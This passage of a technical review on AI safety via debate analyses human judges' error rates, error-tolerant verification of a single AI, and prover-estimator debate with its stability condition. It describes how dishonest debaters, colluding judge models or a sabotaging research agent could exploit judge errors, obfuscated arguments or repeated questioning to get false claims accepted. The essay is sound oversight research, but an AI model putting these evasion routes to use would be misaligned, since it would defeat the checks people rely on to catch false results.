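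A natural distribution μ is useful only if the debaters stay close to it. Suppose the judge's error rate under μ is ε. If the debaters make no question more than k times as common as it is under μ, the error rate in the debates is at most kε. For ε = 1%, the limit is 10% when k is 10, but it is 100% when k is 100, which guarantees nothing.

A broad μ also gives B too much power against true claims. Suppose the 99 questions about the papers are among 10,000 equally likely questions. An ε of 1% then lets B overwrite 100 answers, enough to reverse all 99 about the papers. If μ covers only the 99 questions, the same ε doesn't let B change any, because each question has a weight slightly above 1%.

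With the induced distribution, B can't exploit irrelevant questions in this way, but the assumption about people becomes much stronger because it now covers questions that two AI systems chose in order to win. Developers can always observe this distribution in the trained debaters' behavior, whereas they may not know the natural one. But as training continues, the debaters may learn to find more questions that people misjudge, which would make an earlier measurement of ε too low.

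### The dispute over measuring ε

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could decide what ε should be. Experiments can't verify it for many of the questions that matter, because those questions have no known correct answers to compare with the human ones.

Irving replied with two suggestions. For some questions, developers can get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams of experts who work longer. If they also know μ, which Irving concedes is hard, they can learn something about ε by comparing these answers with the ordinary ones. If the experts confirm all the ordinary answers in a random sample of only 300 questions, developers can be about 95% confident that the experts would disagree with the ordinary answers on less than 1% of questions. This comparison detects only errors that more time and expertise would correct, so it misses any misconception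 the experts share.

The second suggestion is to choose ε by its effect on performance. Developers would raise it until the system stopped making progress on a task such as AI safety research, then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε at which the system still makes progress, which may be smaller than the true error rate. If people are wrong on 3% of questions and the system stops being useful at an ε of 1%, developers have to choose between a useless system and one without a guarantee.

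Wei Dai also asked what kinds of questions have arguments that survive an ε-fraction of errors, and offered a pessimistic analogy in which a halting oracle replaces the human. The oracle is an imaginary black box that reports whether a given program will ever stop running, which no algorithm can do for every program. The debate is about whether a particular program stops, and μ is uniform over all programs. The oracle's answers relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of the total, so B can overwrite all of them, and A can win only if it can prove the result without the oracle.

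Irving's reply doesn't address the analogy. As Wei Dai noted, it assumes that B chooses the classifier after seeing the question under debate, and the version with Cliff allows this. If the protocol froze Cliff before revealing the question, a dishonest B couldn't target the relevant answers. An honest B could still mark the real human errors, but it would have to know what they were, rather than just find a set of answers that reversed the result.

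Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that theorists need a much more complex theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and these mistakes can be largely random, while manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. By this argument, ε depends partly on what the debaters do to the judge, so an estimate from calm, unassisted raters could be too low for a real debate.

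Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed earlier work that had seemed to show benefits from a simple oversight protocol. They suggest that the apparent benefits came partly from judges answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the AI model. Such a judge makes mistakes when the AI is wrong and the judge doesn't know better. These mistakes could be rare on average and still occur on exactly the false claims that debate should catch.

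UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, another list of research problems, proposes testing whether systematic error falls when researchers weight answers by the raters' confidence, pool several raters, or give them more time. Confidence weighting barely helped the human judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues.

### What the safety case assumes about people

A safety case is an argument, based on evidence, that a system won't cause unacceptable harm where its developers plan to use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It considers the danger of sabotage, for example through false results. The sketch uses debate to train the agent to be honest, and one of its main assumptions is "good human input", meaning that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the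 questions that reach the judge.

In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, M expands every possible argument and counterargument, and an AI model that simulates human judges decides the end of each branch. Developers therefore have to limit systematic error both in human judgment and in the simulation of it. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones.

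For the first limit, they suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can check human judgments against known answers. They point out that good results there may not carry over to questions without known answers. On those questions, researchers can look for familiar biases but may miss unfamiliar ones, and nobody knows how low the systematic error has to be.

For the second limit, Buhl and colleagues worry mainly that a judge model could deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Tests might show that the judge model isn't capable of this deception, though they aren't sure the argument would still work for a very capable judge.

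Persistent error also weakens one of the sketch's later safeguards. Before the company uses a research paper by the agent, a "checker" version of the model debates the paper several times, and the paper has to pass every time. If a false paper had an independent 40% chance of passing each debate, it would pass all five of five debates about 1% of the time, but five debates are no better than one if the judge always misses the paper's flaw. In a forum version of the sketch, UK AISI acknowledges that a saboteur would need a false paper that the reward signal would very reliably fail to detect, and argues that the agent couldn't manage this.

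A false conclusion can be accepted even when every human answer is correct, so limiting the fraction of wrong answers is not enough to prevent this. Buhl and colleagues note that a debater could define a term differently in two subclaims. Human judges who see only the end of each branch may never notice the inconsistency.

They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, but are tentatively optimistic that better tools, a better choice of judges and new protocols could improve it. They restrict the agent to technical questions about AI research and exclude value judgments, because they think moral and emotional biases matter less on technical questions. In a forum comment, Irving says that this field is still biased by the wish to believe that a new safety scheme will work. If human judges share this bias, debaters who argue that a safety method works will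 have an advantage, and a wrong verdict there could be especially harmful.

The harm from the remaining errors depends on where they occur. The forum version of the sketch suggests that people may make fewer mistakes when an error would be severe, in which case the remaining errors would be inconsequential. UK AISI's research agenda raises the possibility that a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to choose where the failures occur, whereas standard learning theory treats them as randomly distributed. Buhl and colleagues plan for this by assuming that every error has the worst possible result and limiting what the agent can do with a few errors.

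### Correlated evidence and later protocols

A year later, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues made a more pessimistic argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026). Many research tasks have no clear criteria for success, and on the hardest of them human approval doesn't show that the work is correct. Errors can enter individual results this way, and also when someone combines many results to judge whether an AI system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues warn that debate and similar methods may not work here, because these methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

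A human judge could assess each of several studies correctly and still be far too confident in their conclusion if the studies share an assumption. Suppose ten studies look for the same dangerous behavior in an AI system, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. Now suppose all ten also rely on one assumption about how the system works, which has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten miss the behavior if it is false. The chance that all ten miss the behavior is then at least 5%. To avoid this overconfidence, the debate has to include the shared assumption as a separate question for the judge.

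Later debate protocols have not solved the problem of persistent error. In prover-estimator debate (2025), A breaks a claim into subclaims and B estimates their probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgment in this protocol as an oracle with one fixed answer per question, and Li and colleagues do the same in their protocol of October 2026. A misconception in such a model is one of the oracle's answers, so the protocol reproduces it. Holland and colleagues instead use the stochastic oracle and state that its answers are independent even when a question repeats, so every error in their model is independent noise around the oracle's probability.

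UK AISI lists as an open problem whether B, in prover-estimator debate, could block questions that exploit systematic human bias. *Can we trust the judge*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would instead have a third AI flag subclaims likely to exploit human biases. Developers would still need examples of real human errors to train or test this AI, so they would face the same lack of known answers that makes ε hard to measure.

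Irving also mentioned the option of leaving the debate rules alone and converting N into a computation that tolerates wrong answers. Chen and colleagues study computations whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, and use these computations to check a single AI without an opponent.

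## Verifying error-tolerant computations with a single AI

Chen and colleagues, in a paper for the July 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, ask whether a person could check one AI without an opponent. Debate assumes that the two models have the right incentives and equal abilities, and that one of them is truthful. Chen and colleagues doubt that these assumptions are realistic. They worry most about the last one, which rests on the 2018 debate paper's idea that telling a lie is harder than refuting one. That idea may be false for some tasks.

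Debate theorists use self-play to give both sides the same abilities, and their theorems show that honesty is rewarded. But the user still has to trust that training has produced a debater that plays honestly. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) add in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the models is trustworthy.

### What the opponent was doing

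Suppose an AI claims that all 100 clauses of a contract are sound, but one is bad. In a debate, the opposing AI names the bad clause and the judge asks one question about it. With a single AI, the verifier has to find the clause itself. If it picks clauses at random, it has to check 99 of them for a 99% chance of catching the lie. With 10,000 clauses, it has to check 9,900.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, prove that no cleverer method avoids this in general. Their proof uses a random oracle, which has a fixed, randomly drawn answer to every question, so no answer gives a clue to any other. For any length t, there is a computation of t steps that such a verifier can't check if its number of questions grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the verifier can exchange messages with the AI, and even if it only has to withstand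 cheaters with limited access to the oracle.

The theorem shows that no single method works for every computation and every oracle. A method could still work in special cases, and human judgment is far more predictable than a random oracle. Chen and colleagues study two such cases: computations that tolerate some wrong answers and oracles with a simple algebraic form.

### Robust computations

A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so an answer counts as wrong only if it differs from the oracle's answer to the question actually asked. For example, if a false answer causes the caffeine review to include a trial it should have dropped, true answers to the extra questions about that trial do not count as errors.

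The robustness of a majority vote depends on its margin. In the earlier example, where 66 of 99 papers support a claim, the result stays the same after any 16 changes, so ε is about 16%.

Chen and colleagues require robustness on every input of a given length, and a plain majority vote fails this requirement because some inputs are nearly tied. Guan and colleagues require robustness only on the input under review. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) relaxes this further, requiring it only when the claim is false. In that case, the AI must be unable to make the claim look true unless at least a fraction ε of the answers are false.

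Even this weakest version applies to few checklists. If five of 100 clauses are bad, the AI has to lie about all five, so ε is 5%. If only one is bad, ε is 1%, or 1/T in a contract with T clauses. The verifier's work grows with 1/ε, so with a single bad clause it ends up checking nearly the whole contract. Chen and colleagues open their paper with the example of a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. Their result for robust computations doesn't make that contract quick to check unless bad passages are common.

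The redundancy Chen and colleagues suggest, such as asking several people each question, reduces random mistakes but doesn't make a checklist more robust. To hide one bad clause, the AI has to falsify just over half of the answers about that clause, which is only about 1/(2T) of all the answers. ε-robustness would require a single bad clause to change the answers to a sizable share of M's questions. Repetition can, however, make the same checklist K-Lipschitz with a small K, because that condition limits the effect of small shifts in the answer probabilities. Chen and colleagues leave open how to model redundancy theoretically.

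They also argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and an output that depends on a few of their answers isn't very meaningful. This argument is good for a vote among 99 papers but weaker for a contract, where one objection may be the only answer that matters.

### How the protocol works

In the simplest case, no question depends on an earlier answer. The AI claims that M outputs yes, and the protocol has four steps:

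1. The AI runs M and records every question with its answer.
2. The AI and the verifier exchange messages in a proof that this record makes M output yes. To finish the proof, the verifier has to read only a few entries, on the order of 1/ε.
3. The AI sends those entries. The verifier puts each question to the oracle and rejects the claim if any answer differs.
4. The AI proves, by a standard method, that M really asks those questions on this input.

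Step 2 uses an interactive proof of proximity. The verifier can read very little of the record because the guarantee is weaker than that of an ordinary proof. The verifier reliably rejects a record only if more than a fraction ε of the entries would have to change for M to output yes.

Robustness makes this weaker promise sufficient. If the claim is false, M outputs no on the true record and on every record that differs from it in at most a fraction ε of the entries. The proof therefore reliably rejects the true record. Steps 3 and 4 force the AI to send entries from the true record, so its false claim fails.

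Step 4 fails when questions depend on earlier answers, because the verifier would need those answers to know M's next question. Chen and colleagues sort the questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from earlier levels. They then run one proof of proximity per level, working backward from the last. Each proof guarantees only that some record close to the true one fits what the AI has said. Many records are that close, so the AI could use one to defend an entry and a different one to defend the next.

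To prevent this, the AI starts by sending a checksum for each level, a string of bits calculated from the whole record of that level. The checksums come from error-correcting codes, so two different records that are both close to the true one never share a checksum. This commits the AI to at most one such record per level, and every later proof must also show that the record matches its checksum.

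A cryptographic version replaces the checksums with a hash tree, which condenses the record into one short string. An AI with limited computing power can't find a second record that gives the same string. The AI sends the string and proves that it knows a matching record that makes M output yes. The verifier then picks 2/ε entries at random and compares them with the oracle's answers. If more than a fraction ε of the entries are false, the verifier misses all of them with probability at most e⁻², or about 13.5%.

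### What it costs

In the table, q is the number of questions M asks, L is the number of levels, D is the length of the longest chain of operations in M, and n is the length of the input. In the first two rows, a false claim passes with probability at most 2^(−σ). The entries omit constant and logarithmic factors and the length of the questions.

| Setting | Guarantee holds against | Verifier's time | Questions to the oracle | Rounds of messages |
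| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust M, independent questions | any AI | σ(εqD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε | D |
| Robust M, questions that depend on earlier answers | any AI | σL(εqD + 1/ε + n) | σL/ε | LD |
| Robust M, hash tree | only AIs with limited computing power | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | constant |
| Low-degree oracle | only AIs with limited computing power | n | 1 | logarithmic |

In the first three rows, the number of human answers doesn't depend on how many questions M asks, if ε and L stay fixed. In the first two rows, the verifier's time depends on the number of questions, q. With ε = 5%, a million questions and D = 100, the term εqD is five million steps, more than the number of questions. The verifier can reduce this by running the protocol with a smaller ε, since a computation that tolerates 5% of wrong answers also tolerates 0.01%. At 0.01%, εqD falls to 10,000, but the human workload is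 on the order of 1/ε, which rises from 20 to 10,000. When people are the oracle, the larger ε is usually better, because a machine step costs much less than a human answer.

The hash tree avoids this trade-off but relies on an unproven assumption about what AIs can't compute. Guan and colleagues question whether it is wise to rely on such assumptions now that AI is putting them under closer scrutiny. They point to AI-discovered results, still under review when they wrote, that would, if correct, refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain search problems must take to solve.

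The last row of the table applies if the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial over a finite number system, and it doesn't require robustness. The AI commits to one polynomial that encodes all of M's questions and another that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point and asks the oracle one question to check that the two polynomials are consistent there. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point, so even a single false answer in the record can be detected at almost every point.

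A database owner can extend the data to such a polynomial by a standard construction. Nobody knows how to do this for human judgment. The verifier would have to ask a person about a random point, which would almost never correspond to a meaningful question.

### Noise in the verifier's own checks

Chen and colleagues describe the setting as "noise-tolerant" in their abstract. The tolerance is a property of M, whose output is robust to some wrong answers. The oracle is a fixed function, and the verifier rejects the claim at the first mismatch. Chen and colleagues don't consider what happens if the verifier asks a person and gets an unusual answer.

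A simplified spot check shows how much noise in human answers matters. Suppose a false claim requires false answers in at least 5% of a long record. If the verifier checks 90 random entries, it misses all the false ones with probability 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. Now suppose the claim is true and the AI has recorded the usual human answer to every question, but fresh noise makes people give a different answer 1% of the time. The chance of at least one mismatch in 90 checks is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, so a verifier that rejects any mismatch would fail an honest AI about 60% of the time.

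If the AI had collected its answers from people, one per question, its record would also contain noise. Two independent answers to the same question differ about 2% of the time, and the honest AI would then fail 83% of the time.

The verifier could allow a few mismatches, or ask several people at each check and take the majority answer. The table compares these options for 1% fresh noise and 5% false answers.

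| Rule | Human answers | Honest AI fails | False claim passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 checks, no mismatch allowed | 90 | 59.5% | 0.4% |
| 270 checks, up to 7 mismatches allowed | 270 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 90 checks, majority of three, no mismatch allowed | 270 | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 90 checks, majority of five, no mismatch allowed | 450 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

For noise this low, the repair needs only a few hundred human answers, however long M is. The stochastic debate protocol needs millions because its judge has to measure the exact share of raters who say yes, whereas the verifier here only has to find out which answer is more common.

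Allowing mismatches suits the hash-tree version, in which the AI commits to its record before it learns which entries the verifier will check. In the version with proofs of proximity, the AI learns the positions before it sends the entries, so it could lie about a few that matter, and the existing proof wouldn't cover this. Taking a majority at each check works in both versions, as long as the oracle represents the more common answer.

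If 2% of M's questions split people evenly, each check has a 1% chance of a mismatch however many people answer, and the honest AI again fails 60% of the time. Noisier questions also require more answers. If people give the usual answer only 80% of the time, the verifier needs about 31 per check, or 2,800 in total, to keep an honest AI's risk of failure below 1%.

Prediction errors have the same effect as fresh noise. In practice the AI would predict most human answers, and if it gets 1% of them wrong, it fails the strict test about 60% of the time. Asking more people doesn't fix this, because they would only confirm that the prediction was wrong. A test that allows some mismatches helps, as long as the prediction error rate stays well below ε.

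Persistent error doesn't cause mismatches, because the AI records the common misconception and the people the verifier asks share it, so the check passes. Here robustness is useful in the way Chen and colleagues intend. If people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of M's questions, correcting their answers wouldn't change the output. The verifier also faces no opponent who could steer it toward the one question that people misjudge, so a sound claim doesn't lose because of a single misconception.

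However, human errors use up some of the margin. If judges wrongly reject 10 of the 66 supporting papers, the outcome of the vote stays the same under at most six more changes, so the verifier should set ε at 6% instead of 16%, which takes nearly three times as many checks. The verifier would need an estimate of the human error rate to choose this ε, and Irving's protocol has the same difficulty.

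### Rewinding and signed answers

Guan and colleagues avoid both the cryptography and the heavy proofs. The verifier saves a snapshot of the AI's state and restores it before each question about the record, so the AI's answer can't depend on the verifier's other questions, much as in cross-examination with separate copies. The guarantee holds even against an AI with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the AI can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't restore.

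One test of the protocol used a digit classifier like the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. M shows the classifier many random six-pixel views of one image and outputs whether the classifier favors a given digit on most of them. The verifier had to query the classifier a median of 76 times for 256 views and 80 times for 67 million views, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false claim. The protocol doesn't depend on how often the classifier is wrong, because it treats the classifier's answers, including its mistakes, as the oracle's answers.

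The honest AI passed every run, as it was certain to, because a fixed network always gives the same answer to the same view. With 1% fresh noise instead, 76 strict checks would have produced at least one mismatch 53% of the time.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this task doesn't need an AI prover, since the verifier could estimate the majority by sampling about as many views itself. They also chose images on which the vote was fairly robust. The protocol is useful when M processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions. Chen and colleagues list as an open question which realistic oversight tasks of this kind are robust.

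Spot checks must also be unpredictable. Goldwasser and Kalai show this for a majority vote in a setting where the AI sends a single proof that anyone can check. If the checking procedure uses no randomness and asks few questions, and the shared public data is short, a cheating AI can work out which answers matter and falsify the rest. Their protocol for robust computations therefore gives the verifier a secret key that hides the sample from the AI.

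Goldwasser and Kalai also propose a method that needs neither robustness nor any questions from the verifier. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), a paper on confidential data, proposes one too. In both, the oracle digitally signs every answer, and the AI can't forge the signatures. The AI then proves that M outputs yes when it runs on the signed answers. This works even for a contract with one bad clause. Chiesa and colleagues describe it as replacing the honest opponent, or the robust computation, with trust in the signer.

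When the signer is a person, the savings in human work disappear. The AI can't sign its own predictions, so people have to answer every question in a full run of M, which is the work that debate was meant to avoid.

Fresh noise also lets a dishonest AI get the signature it wants by repeating a question. If reviewers approve a certain bad clause 1% of the time, the AI will need 100 requests on average to get a genuine signed approval. The proofs exclude this by assuming that the oracle has only one answer to each question. Human signers would have to keep a record of their answers and refuse to answer the same question twice.

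## Prover-estimator debate and the stability condition

In the 2023 debate protocol, A has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that for a large change to a program, A would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer in advance any objection B could raise. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that reaches its answer through learned shortcuts, while the human-readable argument is about as long as the model's training data. In that case, a protocol is useless in practice if the work it requires grows with the length of the argument.

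This is why theorists went back to recursive debate, in which A splits a claim into subclaims, B picks one to dispute, and A splits that one again. Suppose A splits each claim into ten subclaims and the debate goes six levels deep. The full argument has a million claims at the bottom, but A writes down only 60 subclaims, and a human judges one of them.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

The method works only if B can tell which subclaim is false. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* in 2020, after experiments with human debaters, that B often can't. In their simplest example, the question is whether RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography, is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't. A dishonest A says that it is, because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of these two claims must be false, but B would have to factor the number to know which. This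 is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which both debaters know that the argument contains an error but neither can find it. If only one claim at the bottom of the six-level debate is false and B picks subclaims at random, B reaches that claim once in a million debates.

Judges can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano found that in honest arguments about physics questions, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small claim to favor the honest side. They thought this was probably too much to ask of a person.

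### How the protocol works

In prover-estimator debate, B no longer has to find the flaw. B is the estimator and says only how likely each subclaim is to be true. A is the prover and has to say where B's estimates are wrong, and in which direction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025 and revised it in July 2026. It runs as follows:

1. A says whether the main claim is true, and B gives the probability that it is.
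2. A says whether B's number is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. B gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. The protocol draws a set of answers from these probabilities and combines them by a fixed rule, such as a majority vote.
4. A gains the difference between the combined answer and B's earlier number if the difference lies in the direction A named. Otherwise A loses that amount. B's score is always the opposite of A's.
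5. A picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with B's probability for it. After d splits, a human judges the last subclaim, and the human's answer replaces the draw.

The stakes rise from round to round. At the start, A also has a chance of a small bonus, and that chance equals the probability B gives to A's answer.

Suppose A correctly claims that its code works, and B puts the probability at 40%. A says this is too low and proposes three tests, where the code counts as working if at least two pass. If B gives each test an independent 90% chance of passing, these estimates imply a 97% chance that the code works, and A gains 57 points on average. B could avoid the contradiction by giving each test a 43% chance instead. Then A picks a test, the human sees that it passes, and A gains 57 points at a higher stake.

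A gains nothing on average from an obfuscated argument. Suppose A claims that a program of 100 functions is free of bugs, when both debaters know that exactly one function has a bug and neither knows which. B gives the main claim a 0% chance of being true and each function a 99% chance of being free of bugs. A can pick any function and say that 99% is too low. A then gains one point in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 99 points in the remaining one, for an average of zero. B only needs to know how likely each function is to have the bug, so it can answer A without finding the bug.

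The human is a deterministic oracle in this protocol, so the imprecision comes from B's estimates. An estimate of 99% expresses B's own uncertainty, whereas a report of 75% in the 2023 protocol describes the split among raters.

### Stability

The same estimates can defeat a true claim. If all 100 functions are sound, B can still say that exactly one has a bug and give each a 99% chance of being sound. An honest A knows this is false, but whichever function it picks, B is penalized for an error of only one percentage point, even though B is off by 100 points about the whole program.

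The stability condition limits how much error B can hide in this way. Let z be a set of answers to the subclaims, z* the correct answers, and F the rule that combines them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a condition that amounts to the following. The split is ρ-stable if, for every joint probability distribution B might assign to z,

|P(F(z) = 1) − F(z*)| ≤ ρ · max P(zᵢ ≠ zᵢ*)

where the maximum runs over all subclaims i. The left side is B's error on the main claim. On the right is B's largest error on any one subclaim, measured by its marginal probability, which means its overall probability whatever the other answers are. If B is off by at most one point on every subclaim, it can be off by at most ρ points on the main claim.

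For a checklist or a majority vote, ρ is easy to calculate. B's best strategy is to pick at random one of the smallest sets of answers that would reverse the result and call all the answers in it wrong.

| Argument that an honest A makes | Answers B has to reverse | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 clauses of a contract are sound | 1 of 100 | 100 |
| The contract fails, because one clause is bad | the bad one | 1 |
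| 99 of 99 papers support a claim | 50 of 99 | 2.0 |
| 66 of 99 papers support it | 17 of 66 | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 of 50 | 50 |

When two thirds of a vote is in favor, ρ approaches 4 as the vote gets larger. ρ is always at least 1 if changing the answers can change the result, because B can always claim that all the relevant answers are wrong together with the same probability. The error about the main claim therefore need not be larger than the errors about the subclaims, but stability can never guarantee that it is smaller.

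### What the guarantees promise

The completeness guarantee applies when an honest A knows the answer to every subclaim and has a ρ-stable split at every level. To see how the guarantee depends on depth, suppose the stake grows by a factor of ρ each round and reaches 1 when the human answers. It then starts at ρ⁻ᵈ.

Suppose B's error on the current claim is e, and its largest error on a subclaim is e′. By stability, the combined answer is off by at most ρe′, so A's expected gain in this round is at least (e − ρe′) times the stake. A then picks the subclaim with error e′, and the next stake is ρ times as high. At that stake, the amount A can gain from e′ exactly offsets the ρe′ it may have missed. The same happens at every level, and at the bottom the human's answer exposes any remaining error. In total, A gains at least ρ⁻ᵈ times B's error on the main claim. A also receives an opening bonus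 of ρ⁻ᵈ more often the closer B is to the truth, so an honest A expects at least ρ⁻ᵈ overall, whatever B does.

The soundness guarantee limits what any other A can earn. For every strategy of A, there is a B, with computing power not too far above A's, that holds A's expected score to

ρ⁻ᵈ · P(A's answer is correct) + η

averaged over the questions. An A that always answers wrongly earns at most η, which depends on how well A can distinguish B's estimates from the truth. There are about two chances to do so in each round, so B has to keep A's advantage on each below roughly η/(2d).

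With ρ = 4 and d = 5, an honest A is guaranteed only 1/1024 of the final stake, and η must be much smaller than that. If training stops when neither debater can gain more than α by changing its strategy, the two bounds imply that A answers at most a fraction ρᵈ(η + 2α) of questions wrongly. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% at this depth, η + 2α must be at most about 1/100,000.

B needs a lot of computation to reach that accuracy. In the construction by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the number of times B consults A's strategy grows with d²4^q/η², apart from factors for q and the length of the question. The term 4^q arises because B keeps a probability for every combination of answers to the q subclaims. It is about 262,000 for nine papers and about 4 × 10⁵⁹ for 99, so a vote on 99 papers has to be broken into smaller ones. Even with nine papers, five levels and η at one in 100,000, the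 full expression comes to 66 quadrillion. This is an upper limit from a proof. A trained model might reach the same accuracy with far fewer consultations, but nobody has shown that it would.

The proof doesn't give a way to train such a B either. It starts with an estimator that treats all combinations of answers as equally likely. Whenever A's strategy can detect a difference between the estimates and the truth, the proof shifts the estimates toward the truth, and these corrections must end after a limited number of steps. But each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so the procedure proves only that a suitable B exists. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents on prover-estimator games and found that they settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

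### Who needs stability

The calculation for an honest A uses stability at every level, but the argument against a dishonest A doesn't use it. B only has to produce estimates that A can't tell from the truth, and these exist whether A's argument is robust or fragile. Fragile arguments may even be easier for B, because modest doubts about the subclaims are enough to reject the main claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If a true claim has no stable argument, A may get almost no reward for defending it, but defending a false claim doesn't become worthwhile. This is reassuring for a developer who would rather lose a correct answer than accept a wrong one, but a system trained this way could be of little help with contracts and proofs, where every step has to hold.

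Even the protection against false claims holds only on average over questions. The proof rules out errors in B's estimates that A can exploit on average, but B can still be badly wrong on rare questions. If A can gain the full final stake on one question in a million, its average score rises by only one millionth of that stake. A's score on a single question is therefore weak evidence about who was right, although the scores are enough to reward honesty across many questions. Li and colleagues later found a protocol for the same class of problems with a guarantee for each question.

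The guarantee also depends on the order of play. B's estimates are a response to one strategy of A, so the guarantee is for a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. An estimator that does well against one version of A may do badly against another.

### The 2026 correction

The main theorem in the June 2025 version was wrong. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of a subclaim given the answers already drawn for earlier subclaims. The July 2026 revision uses marginal probabilities instead.

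An example with two functions shows how A can exploit B's conditional probabilities. Both debaters know that exactly one function has a bug, but neither knows which, so B's best estimate is that each is sound with probability 50%. Suppose the protocol draws "sound" for the first function. B's conditional probability that the second is sound is then 0, because only one can be sound. But the draw was a coin flip that revealed nothing about the program, so the second function is still sound half of the time. A picks the second function, says that B's 0 is too low, and gains 50 points on average. If the draw for the first function is "faulty", B's conditional probability for the second is 100%, and A gains 50 points on average by saying it is too high.

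A dishonest A could collect this reward without knowing where the bug was. B could prevent this only by giving estimates that didn't fit its view of the whole program, but it would then lose points for the mismatch. If B gives marginal probabilities, its estimate for the second function is 50% whatever the protocol draws for the first, so A's average gain is zero.

The two definitions also differ on which arguments are stable. Suppose all 99 papers in a vote support a claim, and B can doubt each paper by up to ten percentage points. The conditional definition applies that limit after every possible sequence of earlier answers, so B can't make the papers fail together, and the chance that a majority fails is less than one in a billion billion. Under the marginal definition, B can give a 19.8% chance that a random group of 50 papers are all wrong. Each paper is then wrong with probability 10%,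 which is within the limit, but the majority fails 19.8% of the time.

This removes much of the optimism about finding stable arguments. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the first version and said that enough independent evidence for every claim at the bottom could make an argument stable through majority votes. Under the marginal condition, majority votes don't make a checklist more stable. Suppose A supports each of 100 clauses with three pieces of evidence and takes the majority. B can pick one clause at random and say that two of its three pieces of evidence are wrong. B is then completely wrong about the contract, but its error on each piece of evidence is only 1/150. So ρ is 150, which is worse than the 100 of the plain checklist. Repetition lowered K in the 2023 protocol because the errors of separate answers were independent, but the errors in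 B's estimates don't have to be.

Before the correction, Barnes commented on the post, praising the formal work but saying that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had started from. She had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge can get soundness just by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She also pointed out that the stability condition rules out arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof whose steps all have to be correct. In the revised condition, ρ quantifies this and equals T for a proof with T necessary steps.

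### Noise in the human's answer

The theorems assume that the human gives the correct answer at the bottom of the debate. Suppose instead that fresh noise makes that answer wrong 1% of the time. For a true claim with ρ = 4 at every level, B can say that the main claim is certainly false and still be off by only 25 percentage points on each subclaim, 6.25 points one level further down, and 1/256, or about 0.4 points, after four splits. B then reports 99.6% for a subclaim that the human will confirm only 99% of the time, so A loses on average if it says that this estimate is too low.

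So at depth four, a 1% error rate is enough to hide a complete lie about the main claim, and an honest A may earn nothing. At depth three, it can hide an error of up to 64 points. Asking three people and taking the majority cuts the error rate to 0.03%, and B then needs six levels to hide a complete lie. In general, the number of people has to grow only in proportion to the depth, because the majority's error rate falls exponentially as the panel grows. This requires far fewer answers than the millions in the 2023 protocol, but taking the majority works only for fresh noise.

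Persistent error causes a different problem, because A writes the subclaims and picks the one that the human will judge. In a comment on the same post, Charlie Steiner imagined people who rate every claim that has a negative tone as improbable. A could then choose subclaims for which the human's answers are inconsistent. A gains whether B predicts the biased answers, which makes B's estimates contradict one another, or keeps its estimates consistent and disagrees with the human.

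The formal model excludes this case. It derives the correct answer to each claim from the human answers at the bottom, and assumes that every permitted way of splitting a claim leads to the same result. People with a bias like Steiner's could violate that assumption.

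## Sensitivity, depth and the number of debates needed

Prover-estimator debate protects against false claims only on average over questions, and B needs a great deal of computation for its estimates. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of problems without these two drawbacks. B randomly draws one of A's subclaims for A to defend, with probabilities that depend on the structure of A's argument, and no longer has to estimate anything. But B often draws a true subclaim, so a liar can win most single debates, and the number of debates needed to expose one grows exponentially with the depth d.

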